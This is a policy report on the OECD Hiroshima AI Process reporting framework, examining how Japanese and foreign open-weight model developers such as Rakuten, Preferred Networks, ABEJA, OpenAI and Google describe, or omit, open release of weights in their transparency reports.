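In Japan, the best place to report a dangerous capability is probably the Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024. It publishes guidance on testing and red-teaming but is not a regulator, so reporting to it is voluntary. Its secretariat is at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that also takes reports of software vulnerabilities. After a vulnerability is reported, JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, works with the software's maker on a fix and a publication date.

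That second route suits a flaw in the program that runs a model, such as one that lets an attacker take over the computer. It fits less well when the problem is in the weights, because the software may be working correctly when a model explains how to make a toxin, and no single maker can fix every copy.

Several other governments have similar institutes, which have worked together in a network since November 2024. A Japanese developer can ask its own institute to pass on a warning, which is easier than finding a contact in each country. The public incident databases run by the OECD and others are useful once harm has happened and the facts are safe to publish, but they are the wrong place to report a method that should stay secret.

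Some developers also have to report under foreign law. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, and California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. Both laws can apply to open models, but only to those trained with very large amounts of computing power, so they leave out most small developers.

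## What does the OECD reporting framework ask, and which open-weight developers have reported?

Neither version of the OECD's questionnaire includes a question about whether a developer publishes its models' weights. At least 13 organisations that publish weights have reported, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 30 November 2026, eight of the 13 had answered the current version. Several of the largest open-weight developers, including Meta and Alibaba, had answered neither version.

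### How the framework works

In 2024, during Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor use of the Code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an outside review from the Brookings Institution by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), adds that the OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the questionnaire in Paris in February 2025.

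The OECD groups its questions under seven themes, which together cover all eleven actions. It kept the themes when it revised the questionnaire in May 2026, but cut the main questions from 39 to 31.

| Theme | Actions | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Managing risks and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
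| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Benefits to people and the world | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Each organisation writes its own answers, and the OECD publishes them in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff first check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question, and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. Organisations that report can appear under a "HAIP Brand", but the OECD says this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the Code.

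The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand's page if its answers turn out to be inaccurate or its conduct does not match them. Since the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, outsiders will usually have to find any discrepancies, which is easier with open models than with hosted ones. If a company reports that it trained its open model to refuse requests for weapons advice, anyone can download the model and test this, whereas outsiders cannot check how a company reviews the logs of its hosted service.

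### Version 1

Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asked open-ended questions and set no limit on the length of the answers. It mentioned weights in a question on information security, about how an organisation protects its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights". A follow-up question was about how the organisation keeps "model weights", algorithms, servers and datasets in a secure environment.

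Both parts follow the wording of Action 6, so an open-weight developer could answer them by describing how it guards a model before publication.

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, list 17 organisations that helped to shape the framework, including Meta and Mistral AI, a French developer that publishes many of its models. The framework has no question on open release, but this can't be because none of these organisations had experience of it.

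Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) has since published *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), which gives companies new to reporting background advice on how to answer version 1. It suggests that they answer the question on weights by describing encrypted storage in an isolated environment, with access for as few people as possible, which is good advice for weights that a company does not plan to release.

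### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. Respondents now tick boxes for many questions and add explanations in their own words. They also choose one or more roles, so that they can concentrate on the questions that concern them:

- Model developers design, build and train models.
- Application developers build products or services that use models.
- Deployers put AI systems into use.

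These roles do not depend on how a company releases its models. A company would tick "model developer" whether it keeps every model on its own servers or publishes all its weights. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's open model and publishes the result is harder to classify, because it trains a model but does not choose the architecture, which the OECD's definition also mentions.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* mentions weights only once, in a box for organisations that store "model weights, datasets, and algorithms" securely. The wording no longer includes "unreleased". An open-weight developer can truthfully tick the box if it securely stores the models it has not published, but a reader could not tell from the tick that its other models were on a public website.

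The table compares the questions closest to open release.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | How the organisation limits access to unreleased weights and stores weights securely | A box for secure storage of weights |
| Deciding to release | How it tests whether a model is fit to leave development | Who decides on deployment, on what evidence, and with what safeguards, such as a phased release |
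| Dealing with problems afterwards | How it addresses vulnerabilities and misuse, including after deployment | Boxes for monitoring, finding root causes and controlling AI agents, plus "other" |
| Marking content | Whether it uses watermarks or labels, and how | The same, with room to say whether it tested them against removal |
| Whether the public can download the weights | No question | No question |

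A developer can still explain its open release in version 2.0, probably best under the question about deployment decisions, where it could describe its worst-case tests and why it released the weights. But nothing prompts it to do so, and it can answer every question without mentioning the subject.

The tick-boxes could also make very different practices look alike. One company might scan every request to its hosted model for signs of misuse, while another publishes weights and looks through the news once a month, and both could tick "Conduct post-deployment monitoring". The OECD offers no box for a developer that can't observe most use of its model.

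The OECD framework covers AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence, much more directly than open weights. Version 2.0 has a yes-or-no question on whether an organisation develops or deploys agents, followed by a list of controls. A similar pair of questions would work for open-weight models: whether the organisation publishes any, and which of its other answers apply to them.

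### Who has reported

The OECD's public list showed 60 reports on 30 November 2026. Organisations published 25 of them under version 1 in 2025. On 2 October 2026, the OECD published the 31 it had received between June and September. It added four more in November, from By My Side Labs in Korea, SUHUL in the United States, Cognisant in Japan and Odysai in France, none of which is a well-known developer of open models.

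Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round reported again in the second, along with 15 new ones. Nine of the 31 reports in the second round came from France, which had none in 2025. The number from Japan fell from nine to seven.

The next table lists the reporting organisations known to publish weights. The examples come from the companies' public releases because the questionnaires would not show them. The list may omit smaller organisations that published models few people noticed. The page counts are from Bogen and colleagues.

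| Organisation | Example of published weights | Version 1 report | Pages | Version 2.0 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jamba | 20 March 2025 | 12 | None |
| Preferred Networks (Japan) | PLaMo | 11 April 2025 | 13 | None |
| Microsoft (US) | Phi | 15 April 2025 | 60 | 2 October 2026 |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | 15 April 2025 | 30 | 2 October 2026 |
| Salesforce (US) | xLAM | 15 April 2025 | 34 | 2 October 2026 |
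| SoftBank (Japan) | Sarashina, from a subsidiary | 16 April 2025 | 15 | None |
| Google (US) | Gemma | 18 April 2025 | 28 | 2 October 2026 |
| KDDI (Japan) | Japanese versions of Llama, from its subsidiary ELYZA | 18 April 2025 | 17 | 2 October 2026 |
| Fujitsu (Japan) | Fugaku-LLM, made with universities and others | 22 April 2025 | 17 | 2 October 2026 |
| Rakuten (Japan) | RakutenAI-7B | 23 April 2025 | 14 | 2 October 2026 |
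| Amazon (US) | Ergo | 31 October 2025 | 23 | None |
| ABEJA (Japan) | Japanese versions of Qwen | 18 November 2025 | 10 | None |
| Cohere (Canada) | Command A | None | – | 2 October 2026 |

OpenAI published its first report almost four months before it released gpt-oss, so only its second report could cover that release.

Most of these companies also host models, which makes their reports harder to interpret. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and only one focused mainly on specific models. If a company hosts its flagship model and releases the weights of a smaller one, a company-wide statement that it monitors for misuse may be accurate for the flagship but mean very little for the smaller model.

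### Pledges and absences

When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. The Japanese ministry puts the number at 57. Only about 20 of them had a version 2.0 report on the list by 30 November. Mistral AI, H Company (a French developer of AI agents that has published weights), Preferred Networks, SoftBank, ABEJA and Amazon had pledged but did not yet have one.

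Digital Policy Alert, in *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, names 13 companies that committed in February 2025 to reporting. All 13 did report, although Amazon took until October, six months after the first deadline. According to *Inside AI risk management*, the OECD accepts reports at any time, and those that arrive by 15 January 2027 will inform its next analytical report. A late report therefore doesn't mean that a company broke its pledge. Companies can also report without pledging first, and Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi did so without appearing on the list of pledges.

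The OECD expects organisations to report at least every 12 months and may remove those that don't from the brand's page. By the end of November, all five organisations in the table without a version 2.0 report had passed the 12-month limit. AI21 Labs, which was not on the list of pledges, had not reported for more than 20 months.

Seven large open-weight developers appear in neither the reports nor the pledges: Meta, IBM, Nvidia (the chip company, which also publishes models), Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi) and Z.AI. The Decoder's article *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* names Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face and Mistral among the signatories of an open letter supporting open-weight models. Of those five, only Microsoft had reported.

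To report, an organisation must be based in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China appears to meet none of these conditions, so Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI probably could not report from there. This seriously limits what the framework can show about open weights, since many of the most widely used open models are Chinese. Meta, IBM and Nvidia are based in the United States and are eligible.

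### Why companies take part, and what they find hard

Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations in April and May 2025. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four American, and nine of the 11 are in the table above. The researchers spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company, in most cases speaking to the people who had written its report. The interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves.

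The companies wrote their reports for different readers. Some wanted to show international bodies that they were in line with emerging norms, and others hoped to win regulators' trust and perhaps influence new laws. Companies that sell to other businesses wrote for clients choosing a supplier. Others wrote for the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs. Many also valued the effect of reporting inside the company, because departments that rarely spoke to each other had to agree on an answer.

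These motives help explain why the reports are so uneven. A report for a regulator might concentrate on who approves a release, while an engineer who wants to build on an open model needs test results and known faults. A company writing for its customers could easily overlook people who download the weights for free and may never have spoken to the company.

The interviewees complained mainly that they did not understand some of the questions or know how much detail to give. They were unsure whether to describe one model or the whole company. Those whose companies both develop and use AI did not know which role to answer for. The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending partly on internal coordination, which several Japanese companies found a significant challenge.

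Some interviewees saw an advantage in the OECD's broad term "advanced AI systems", because it let companies also report on newer work, such as small language models and the use of open-weight models. That remark is about companies that build on someone else's weights. The published findings do not address the problems of companies that release their own.

Many of those involved also disliked the idea of a league table. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. The researchers came to agree that simple scores could discourage companies from reporting, or lead them to pursue a better score instead of openness. The concern is fair, but without some agreed way to compare reports, a company that describes its open release in detail gets little more credit than one that leaves it out.

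The researchers interviewed only companies that had reported, so the interviews can't explain why other developers did not. Bogen and colleagues tried to reach a wider group with a survey, which drew 110 responses, including some from people who had never heard of the framework. About half of the respondents knew of it but not in detail. The reviewers also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework went on to use it.

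### What the OECD has found in the reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers the first 20 reports, so it does not include the later ones from Amazon and ABEJA. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises it in ten findings. For example, developers of highly capable models had set capability levels at which they add safeguards, and some organisations released systems in stages. Larger firms were testing watermarks, but few organisations used them.

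None of the ten findings is about open release, but the one on transparency is relevant to it. Companies with consumer products tended to publish model cards, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. People who download open weights without being customers don't receive those contracts, so a business supplier that starts publishing models needs another way to inform them.

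Bogen and colleagues were more critical of the reports. They found that most answers were too general to verify and that most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Many described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some answered only with a link to a page that could later change. These weaknesses would make it hard to judge an open release even if a company mentioned one.

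In late 2026 the OECD began a series of articles on the version 2.0 reports. The first looks at who reported and how they manage risk in general. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, draws on answers to a direct question about AI agents. Of the 31 reporting organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 have specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, and eight describe assessments that look beyond the model to the tools, data and systems it can reach.

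The OECD could produce those figures because it had asked every respondent about agents. It has studied open-weight models in separate papers, but it cannot get a matching count of open-weight developers from the tick-box answers. Getting that count requires reading the written answers to see which companies chose to mention open weights.

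## What do Japanese developers' reports say about open release?

Six Japanese companies that publish weights have answered the OECD's questionnaire, and four of them mentioned their open models in the reports they filed in 2025. Rakuten presented its models as a benefit to society, Preferred Networks cited one as evidence of transparency, and SoftBank wrote that it publishes model cards for its public models. Only ABEJA explained how people can report faults in a model they have downloaded. KDDI and Fujitsu did not mention open release.

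All these answers come from reports under version 1 of the framework, all titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. Rakuten, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, KDDI, Fujitsu, NTT and NEC published theirs in April 2025, and ABEJA followed in November. Five of the eight have since reported under version 2.0, so their current answers may differ.

| Company | Weights it has published | What it wrote about open release in 2025 | Theme | Version 2.0 report |
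|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | RakutenAI-7B, Rakuten AI 2.0 and 2.0 mini, and later 3.0 | Free release benefits society | Benefits | 2 October 2026 |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 100B | Links to the model as evidence about training data | Transparency | None |
| SoftBank | Sarashina, from its subsidiary SB Intuitions | Model cards accompany public models | Transparency | None |
| ABEJA | Japanese versions of Qwen | People can report faults and read incident notices where they download the model | Risk evaluation; governance and incidents | None |
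| KDDI | Japanese versions of Llama, from its subsidiary ELYZA | Nothing | – | 2 October 2026 |
| Fujitsu | Fugaku-LLM, made with universities and others | Nothing | – | 2 October 2026 |
| NTT | Sells its tsuzumi models commercially | Nothing | – | 2 October 2026 |
| NEC | Sells its cotomi models commercially | Nothing | – | 2 October 2026 |

### Rakuten: open models as a benefit to society

Rakuten, an online retailer and mobile operator, released Rakuten AI 2.0 and the smaller 2.0 mini in February 2025, according to Rakuten Today's *Rakuten AI in 2025*. Rakuten filed its report two months later. It mentioned open models in three of its four answers under the last theme, on benefits. It wrote that releasing them speeds up innovation, supports education, and gives researchers and community groups free access to the technology. These are real benefits and a fair answer to questions about Action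 9.

Rakuten did not mention its open models under the other six themes. On risk, it wrote that a safety department tests models and systems, and that a quality department does its own checks before release. It also filters its models' inputs and outputs and monitors its services, but these measures work on systems that Rakuten runs, so they do not protect somebody who downloads the weights. Rakuten also described removing personal, sexual and violent material from its training data, which does carry over to a downloaded model.

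Rakuten assessed the risks of 48 uses of AI between January and March 2025, the quarter in which it published Rakuten AI 2.0. It did not say whether publishing weights was one of them.

Rakuten's answers on transparency were less detailed. When asked about public documents on what its systems can and can't do, it answered that it "plans to release the relevant documents" to comply with the law. It answered "N/A" to six questions, including how it shares the results of risk evaluations. The company was already doing more than these answers suggested. In the model card for 2.0 mini, Rakuten (2025) warned that the model can produce biased, inaccurate or unsafe output, which is very general but still publicly documents a limit. Perhaps the people who wrote the report don't publish the models.

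In October 2025, Saito and Hirate (2025) of Rakuten gave a government panel on AI security more detail in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* (AI safety measures at Rakuten Group). They described a risk review during development, strict limits on sensitive training data, and work on filters and a fuller monitoring system. They said they had no major concern about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, because of how Rakuten develops its models. This seems to cover only Rakuten's own training. A company that starts from another developer's weights also inherits the effects of the data used to train them.

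### Preferred Networks: an open model as evidence of transparency

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that develops AI models and chips, gave a much better answer on training data. It linked to a blog post, a research paper and the Hugging Face page for PLaMo 100B, so readers could check the information.

Preferred Networks' answers on safety testing are harder to interpret. Under the first theme, it wrote that it was "considering implementing red team testing" for its language model products, and that an outside organisation would do the work. Under the second, it wrote that it conducts red-team tests of products "as necessary" before release. Both could be true if it had red-teamed other products but not its language models, or the answers may have come from different departments. It was also still considering tests for bias.

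People could already download PLaMo 100B by then. If Preferred Networks had not yet red-teamed the model, any later red-teaming could not have affected the decision to publish it. The company may still have tested PLaMo 100B before release, since red-teaming is only one way to test a model and the company's answer was about "products".

Preferred Networks wrote that a governance and security team monitors for vulnerabilities and incidents after release, and that outsiders can report problems through its website. Someone who downloaded PLaMo 100B could use that contact point. If an incident occurs, the company plans to tell the customer and, if necessary, share the news through blogs, papers or other media. Someone who only downloaded the weights would probably have to rely on those public channels. The company does not disclose test results unless a contract requires it, so people who download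 a model for free do not receive them.

The company does deserve credit for admitting what it had not yet done. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a guide for companies preparing a report, puts honest disclosure above perfection. Readers learn more from "We are considering it" than from a polished paragraph about red-teaming that doesn't say whether anyone has started.

### SoftBank and ABEJA

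SoftBank, a telecommunications company, came closer to treating open models as having their own risks. It wrote that its model cards for "publicly available models" cover the training environment, the model's structure and its limitations. From the OECD's list of possible contents, it selected safety evaluations, limits and instructions for use. It did not select red-team results or effects on society, although it described red-teaming its models for harmful output, bias and breaches of privacy.

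Two of SoftBank's internal rules may not suit open models. SoftBank rates the risk of its AI projects partly by their number of users and revenue. An open model may earn nothing directly, and SoftBank can't count the people who run it, so the rating could understate the risk. SoftBank also refuses to release services that fail its quality checks, but it stated this rule for commercial services and did not say whether it applies to weights released for free.

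SoftBank was also researching fingerprinting, which lets a developer recognise its own model and claim ownership of it. The same technique might help SoftBank find derivatives with weakened safeguards, which would be useful under Action 2.

ABEJA, an AI company that adapts open models to Japanese, was the most direct about open release. Its version 1 report was the shortest by any developer known to publish weights. It said that anyone can report a vulnerability through the public repository where ABEJA publishes its language model. If an incident occurs, the company said it will post a notice on the service's screen for hosted software and in the repository for "Open Access models". This division is sensible because people who download a model may well return to the page they got it from.

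ABEJA also wrote that it tests every model before release, publishes only those that pass, and takes similar steps after large-scale additional training. If a model fails, ABEJA may retrain it.

ABEJA's report has gaps too. It did not name the tests or publish pass marks. The only way it offered to report faults in its models was open discussion in the repository, and it mentioned no private route for reporting dangerous faults. It also claimed "real-time post-deployment monitoring" across its AI systems, which can't be true of copies on other people's computers. Still, ABEJA showed that a company can discuss open release under the existing questions in only a few sentences.

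### Reports written for customers

KDDI, another telecommunications company, discussed its model-making subsidiary ELYZA only in connection with data and copyright. KDDI wrote that ELYZA automatically filters out offensive, discriminatory and sexual content, then removes other harmful material by hand. ELYZA also doesn't collect data from websites that prohibit automated collection. These measures affect the weights, so they still matter after someone downloads the model. But for ELYZA's versions of Llama, they cover only the data ELYZA added, because Meta chose the data for the original models.

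In its answer on documentation, KDDI says it gives terms of use to users of its advanced AI systems and makes those terms public only for services open to the public. The answer doesn't mention that KDDI's group publishes models.

In its report, Fujitsu did not mention Fugaku-LLM, the language model trained on its Fugaku supercomputer, although it mentioned the supercomputer in an answer about predicting weather disasters. Fujitsu listed what it can tell customers, including the source of the training data, accuracy, vulnerabilities, possible bias and the name of the person responsible. But it provides this information through contracts, at the level each customer requires, and someone who downloads Fugaku-LLM has no such contract. Fujitsu also described a scanner that checks language models against more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities, but did not say whether it had scanned Fugaku-LLM.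 It mentioned open source only in connection with a tool for testing fairness.

NTT and NEC had less reason to discuss open weights. NTT has sold tsuzumi since March 2024, and CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies* lists NEC's cotomi v3 under a commercial licence. In its report, NTT planned to monitor records of users' prompts and the model's answers. NEC wrote in its report that it prepares a licence agreement for each model and explains problems to the customer concerned, not to the public. These approaches suit models sold to customers but would not work for weights that anyone can download.

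### Rakuten AI 3.0

In July 2025, Rakuten (2025) announced that it had been selected for GENIAC, a government programme that mainly provides computing resources for developing AI. In December, Rakuten (2025) announced the resulting model, Rakuten AI 3.0, which it planned to extend across its own services before publishing the weights in the spring. Rakuten (2026) released them on 17 March under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

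Using a model in hosted services before releasing its weights is a good way to find faults while the developer can still fix them for everyone. But Rakuten fine-tuned the model between December and March, so anything it learned from the earlier version may not apply to the weights it published. Rakuten reported cutting costs by up to 90% in trials, but did not report any safety results from them.

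Rakuten's model card lists 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The suggested launch command splits the model across eight processors. Few people can run a model this large at home, so if Rakuten found a fault, it could probably reach many users through hosting companies.

The table compares the announcement and the model card with Actions 1 to 4, and adds what Rakuten wrote in its 2025 report where relevant.

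| Action | Documented | Missing from the announcement and card | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluate and reduce risks | Ability tests; use in Rakuten's own services before release | Any safety result, including the effect of further fine-tuning | Whether Rakuten ran safety tests and kept the results private |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities and misuse | A public page for raising issues, and a general website | A private address for security reports, and a promised time for replies | Whether Rakuten's vulnerability programme covers faults in weights |
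| 3. Report abilities and limits | Size, languages, licence, running instructions and a general warning | Specific weaknesses, inappropriate uses and the name of the base model | Which filters Rakuten adds when it runs the model itself |
| 4. Share information | In the 2025 report, contacts with Japan's AI Safety Institute and industry groups | An evaluation report, or a plan for warning people who downloaded the model | Whether Rakuten shared any results privately |

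Rakuten tested the model on Japanese culture and history, graduate-level reasoning, competition mathematics and following instructions. The morning after the release, it updated some of the scores in its announcement for two rival models, one of them from ABEJA. Rakuten evidently cared about making the comparison accurate, but none of its published tests measured refusals, bias or dangerous knowledge.

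The warning in the card is nearly the same as the one for 2.0 mini, but Rakuten (2026) added that people should "ensure appropriate safeguards are in place" before using the model in a finished product. The advice is sound, but a small firm may not know which safeguards are appropriate. Rakuten filters harmful requests and answers in its own services, so it could have said what those filters catch and recommended an equivalent.

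Rakuten's procedures for ordinary software faults are better than the card shows. In its 2025 report, Rakuten described a vulnerability disclosure programme it has run since 2023 and said it was registered with JPCERT/CC, which coordinates fixes for software flaws. The card's contact section omits both. Linking to the programme and stating whether it accepts reports of faults in the model's behaviour would have filled much of the gap under Action 2.

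### Which model did Rakuten start from?

Rakuten wrote that it had built the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community", but did not name a base model in the announcement or the model card. Kocpc, a technology site that harshly criticized the release, reported that developers identified the base model from the configuration file, which tells software how to assemble the weights. The file listed the design as that of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and the number and width of the layers matched. Coinlive also reported that Rakuten had not disclosed the source.

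Rakuten could have copied DeepSeek's published design and trained it from scratch, so the matching design does not prove that it started from DeepSeek's weights. But training from scratch would be very expensive, and Rakuten's own description suggests that it built on an existing model.

Other developers quickly treated Rakuten AI 3.0 as a DeepSeek derivative. According to its model card, Local-Novel-LLM-project made *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR* by subtracting the weights of DeepSeek-V3-0324 from those of Rakuten AI 3.0 and adding the difference to DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 0.53 in Rakuten AI 3.0, the corresponding weight in R1 increases by 0.03. The developers hoped this would transfer what Rakuten's training had taught the model. The method makes sense only if Rakuten's model descends from DeepSeek's. The card names all three source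 models, so it is clearer about the model's origins than Rakuten's card.

The omission matters because a company running Rakuten AI 3.0 needs to know that its model may share any fault a researcher finds in DeepSeek V3. Without the base model's name, readers also can't easily look up earlier safety tests, though they might find little anyway, since DeepSeek has disclosed so little about risks. CodeNote lists Rakuten AI 3.0 as based on Mistral, which conflicts with the model's files. The confusion may come from an older model, RakutenAI-7B, whose architecture is listed as Mistral-7B on NVIDIA's page.

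Kocpc also reports that Rakuten first left out the text of DeepSeek's MIT licence, then added a notice file after criticism. The licence allows almost any reuse, including commercial use, as long as copies keep the original notice. Adding the notice deals with the copyright complaint, but people deciding whether to use a model are more likely to read the model card than a licence file.

Rakuten wrote in its 2025 report that it adopts outside generative models only if they meet its security requirements. If it followed that rule here, it checked the base model before building on it, and a short summary of that check would have been useful evidence under Action 1. Rakuten's first report came 11 months before this release, so only its October 2026 report could have covered it.

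### How much do these gaps show?

The companies could fairly object that the OECD asked about the organisation, not each model. A company with dozens of AI services has to summarise, and it may reasonably focus on the services that bring in most of its customers. That explains a lot of KDDI's and Fujitsu's answers. It is a less convincing explanation for the answers about testing a model before it leaves development and about public documentation, where one sentence on open models would have been enough.

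Many of the models may also fall outside the Code. Rakuten AI 2.0 mini, with about two billion parameters, was far less capable than the most advanced systems of 2025. Rakuten AI 3.0 is a closer case. Rakuten calls it Japan's largest high-performance model, and Coinlive reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several Japanese tests, but GPT-4o was almost two years old by then. If Rakuten AI 3.0 was built on DeepSeek-V3-0324, anyone planning misuse had been able to download a similar model for about a year, so its release probably added little risk.

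However, Rakuten called its open releases "our advanced AI models" when it listed their benefits, so it would be odd not to count them as advanced when discussing their risks. A small marginal risk is a good reason for light testing, but some testing would still be worthwhile because further training can weaken refusals. Rakuten could give the same 200 harmful requests, half in Japanese and half in English, to the base model and its own model, then publish both refusal rates. This would cost very little compared with training the model.

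A test's absence from a report also does not show that the company skipped it. Rakuten's 2025 report left out its own model card, and its staff later described safety work in more detail to a government panel. Missing answers are therefore weak evidence about Action 1, which a developer can carry out in private. They are stronger evidence about Action 3, because unpublished results do not help people who download the model. A company may publish its results outside the OECD's site, so the model card is the next place to look. The card for Rakuten AI 3.0 has no safety results either.

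### Japanese developers that have not reported

Several Japanese developers of open models had no report of their own on the OECD's list on 30 November 2026. They include Sakana AI, Stockmark, CyberAgent and LLM-jp, a research project led by the National Institute of Informatics. The developers of Swallow, a family of Japanese models from the Institute of Science Tokyo and a national research institute, also had no report, although Rakuten compared Rakuten AI 3.0 with one of their models. ELYZA and SB Intuitions appear only through their parent companies.

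The lack of a report is a poor guide to how open these developers are. LLM-jp, for example, has not reported, but it publishes training data and code along with its weights, which is more than most of the companies that reported have done. As a research project, it has no customers to reassure and may see little reason to fill in a questionnaire. Anyone who relied on the OECD's list to find careful Japanese developers would miss it.

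## What do foreign developers' reports say about open release?

In their 2025 reports, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AI21 Labs did not explain how they decide to publish a model's weights or what they do if something goes wrong afterwards. AI21 Labs and Google mentioned public weights as a benefit. Microsoft linked to its open models without saying that anyone could download them, and OpenAI did not mention public weights.

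These answers come from version 1 reports, which the companies filed in March and April 2025. The OECD also lists version 2.0 reports, dated 2 October 2026, from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Anthropic. Those companies may have said more in the newer reports. AI21 Labs has not reported again. Cohere has no 2025 answers because it first reported in October 2026.

| Company | Treatment of open release in 2025 | Evidence |
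|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No mention | Refers only to "unreleased model weights" |
| Salesforce | No mention in its answers on evaluating risk | Describes testing products before launch |
| Google | Mention as a benefit | Offers AlphaFold 3 "via open code and weights" |
| AI21 Labs | Mention as a benefit | Released a model "as open source to advance model architecture" |
| Microsoft | Mention only by link | Lists model cards and papers for its Phi models |
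| Anthropic (for comparison) | No mention | Keeps its main models hosted |

Unlike Japan's ABEJA, nobody in the table treated open release as a risk and described a procedure for it.

### OpenAI: the report before gpt-oss

In April 2025 OpenAI described how it manages models on its own servers. It searches for misuse with automated classifiers, content reviews and human investigators, and responds by "taking action within the platform". It reconsiders risks in light of malicious activity "observed on our platform". Its rule that chatbots should tell people they are talking to an AI also applies to developers "building on our platform".

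OpenAI mentioned weights only in its answer on security. It wrote that it treats unreleased weights as "core intellectual property" and gives access only to people whose roles require it. That answer would still be accurate after an open release, because it covers only unreleased weights.

Many of the other answers would apply less well to an open release. The table applies what OpenAI described in April 2025 to gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released that August.

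| OpenAI's practice in April 2025 | What it means for someone who downloads gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment | Still useful, especially if they cover fine-tuned versions |
| Filtering harmful material out of training data | Affects the weights, though evidence on how long the effect lasts is mixed |
| Training the model to refuse some requests | Comes with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it |
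| Filters on the model's output | Missing unless the user adds some |
| Monitoring accounts and acting against abuse | Does not reach private copies |
| A public feedback form and a bug bounty | Still useful, provided they accept reports about downloaded models |

In one answer, OpenAI wrote that most effective testing and mitigation happens after pre-training, the main stage of training, because filtering the data cannot deal with harms that depend on context. This is reasonable for ChatGPT, where OpenAI controls everything that happens later. It could mislead a reader about an open model, because attackers can most easily undo the safeguards added after pre-training.

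OpenAI also recognised that fine-tuning can change how a system behaves, so "risk scores may need ongoing validation". It probably meant its own updates. The same applies when someone outside the company fine-tunes published weights, but OpenAI can't repeat its tests on a version it has never seen.

None of this shows that OpenAI handled gpt-oss badly. It tested fine-tuned versions before release and warned in the model card that it could not withdraw access. The April report came too early to include this information, which OpenAI published elsewhere. But for almost 14 months after the release, the only OpenAI report on the OECD's site described a company that seemed to offer only hosted models.

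OpenAI's April report predates the release of gpt-oss, so its October 2026 report is needed to see whether it changed its answers after the release. The clearest sign of a change would be an explanation, under the question on deployment decisions, of why OpenAI judged these weights safe to publish. An answer about monitoring that distinguished ChatGPT from downloaded copies would also be an improvement.

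### Google: open weights for science, but no mention of Gemma models

Google did not name its Gemma language models in its April 2025 report to the OECD, but it had told a US agency about them 13 months earlier. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) describes the company as "one of only a handful" to have released both leading closed models and models with open weights, and gives Gemma as an example. The agency had asked specifically about open weights, but the OECD had not.

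Google did mention public weights in its answer on benefits to society. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of molecules and how they interact, which could speed up the search for new medicines. Google wrote that scientists can use most of its abilities free of charge on a Google server or "via open code and weights". (The phrase is generous, since researchers have to apply to Google for the weights and may use them only for non-commercial work.)

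Google discussed AlphaFold 3 only as a benefit, but the model would also have been a good example for the questions on risk. Google offers it both through a server and as weights, and could have explained what extra checks it makes before giving someone the weights.

In Google's report, the name Gemma appears only as part of "ShieldGemma", a set of classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google also wrote that it had published the code of SynthID-Text, its tool for watermarking text, so that other developers could use it with their own models.

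Both tools would help someone running an open model, who doesn't have the filters on Google's servers. An open-release procedure might include such tools, but Google presented them as ways of sharing good practice, not as protections for people who download Gemma.

Some of Google's testing could also suit open models. Google tries to equip a model with extra software and "other augmentations" so that the tests cover systems people are likely to build with it. This is close to testing what others could turn a published model into. But Google did not say whether the augmentations include fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests, the change that matters most for published weights.

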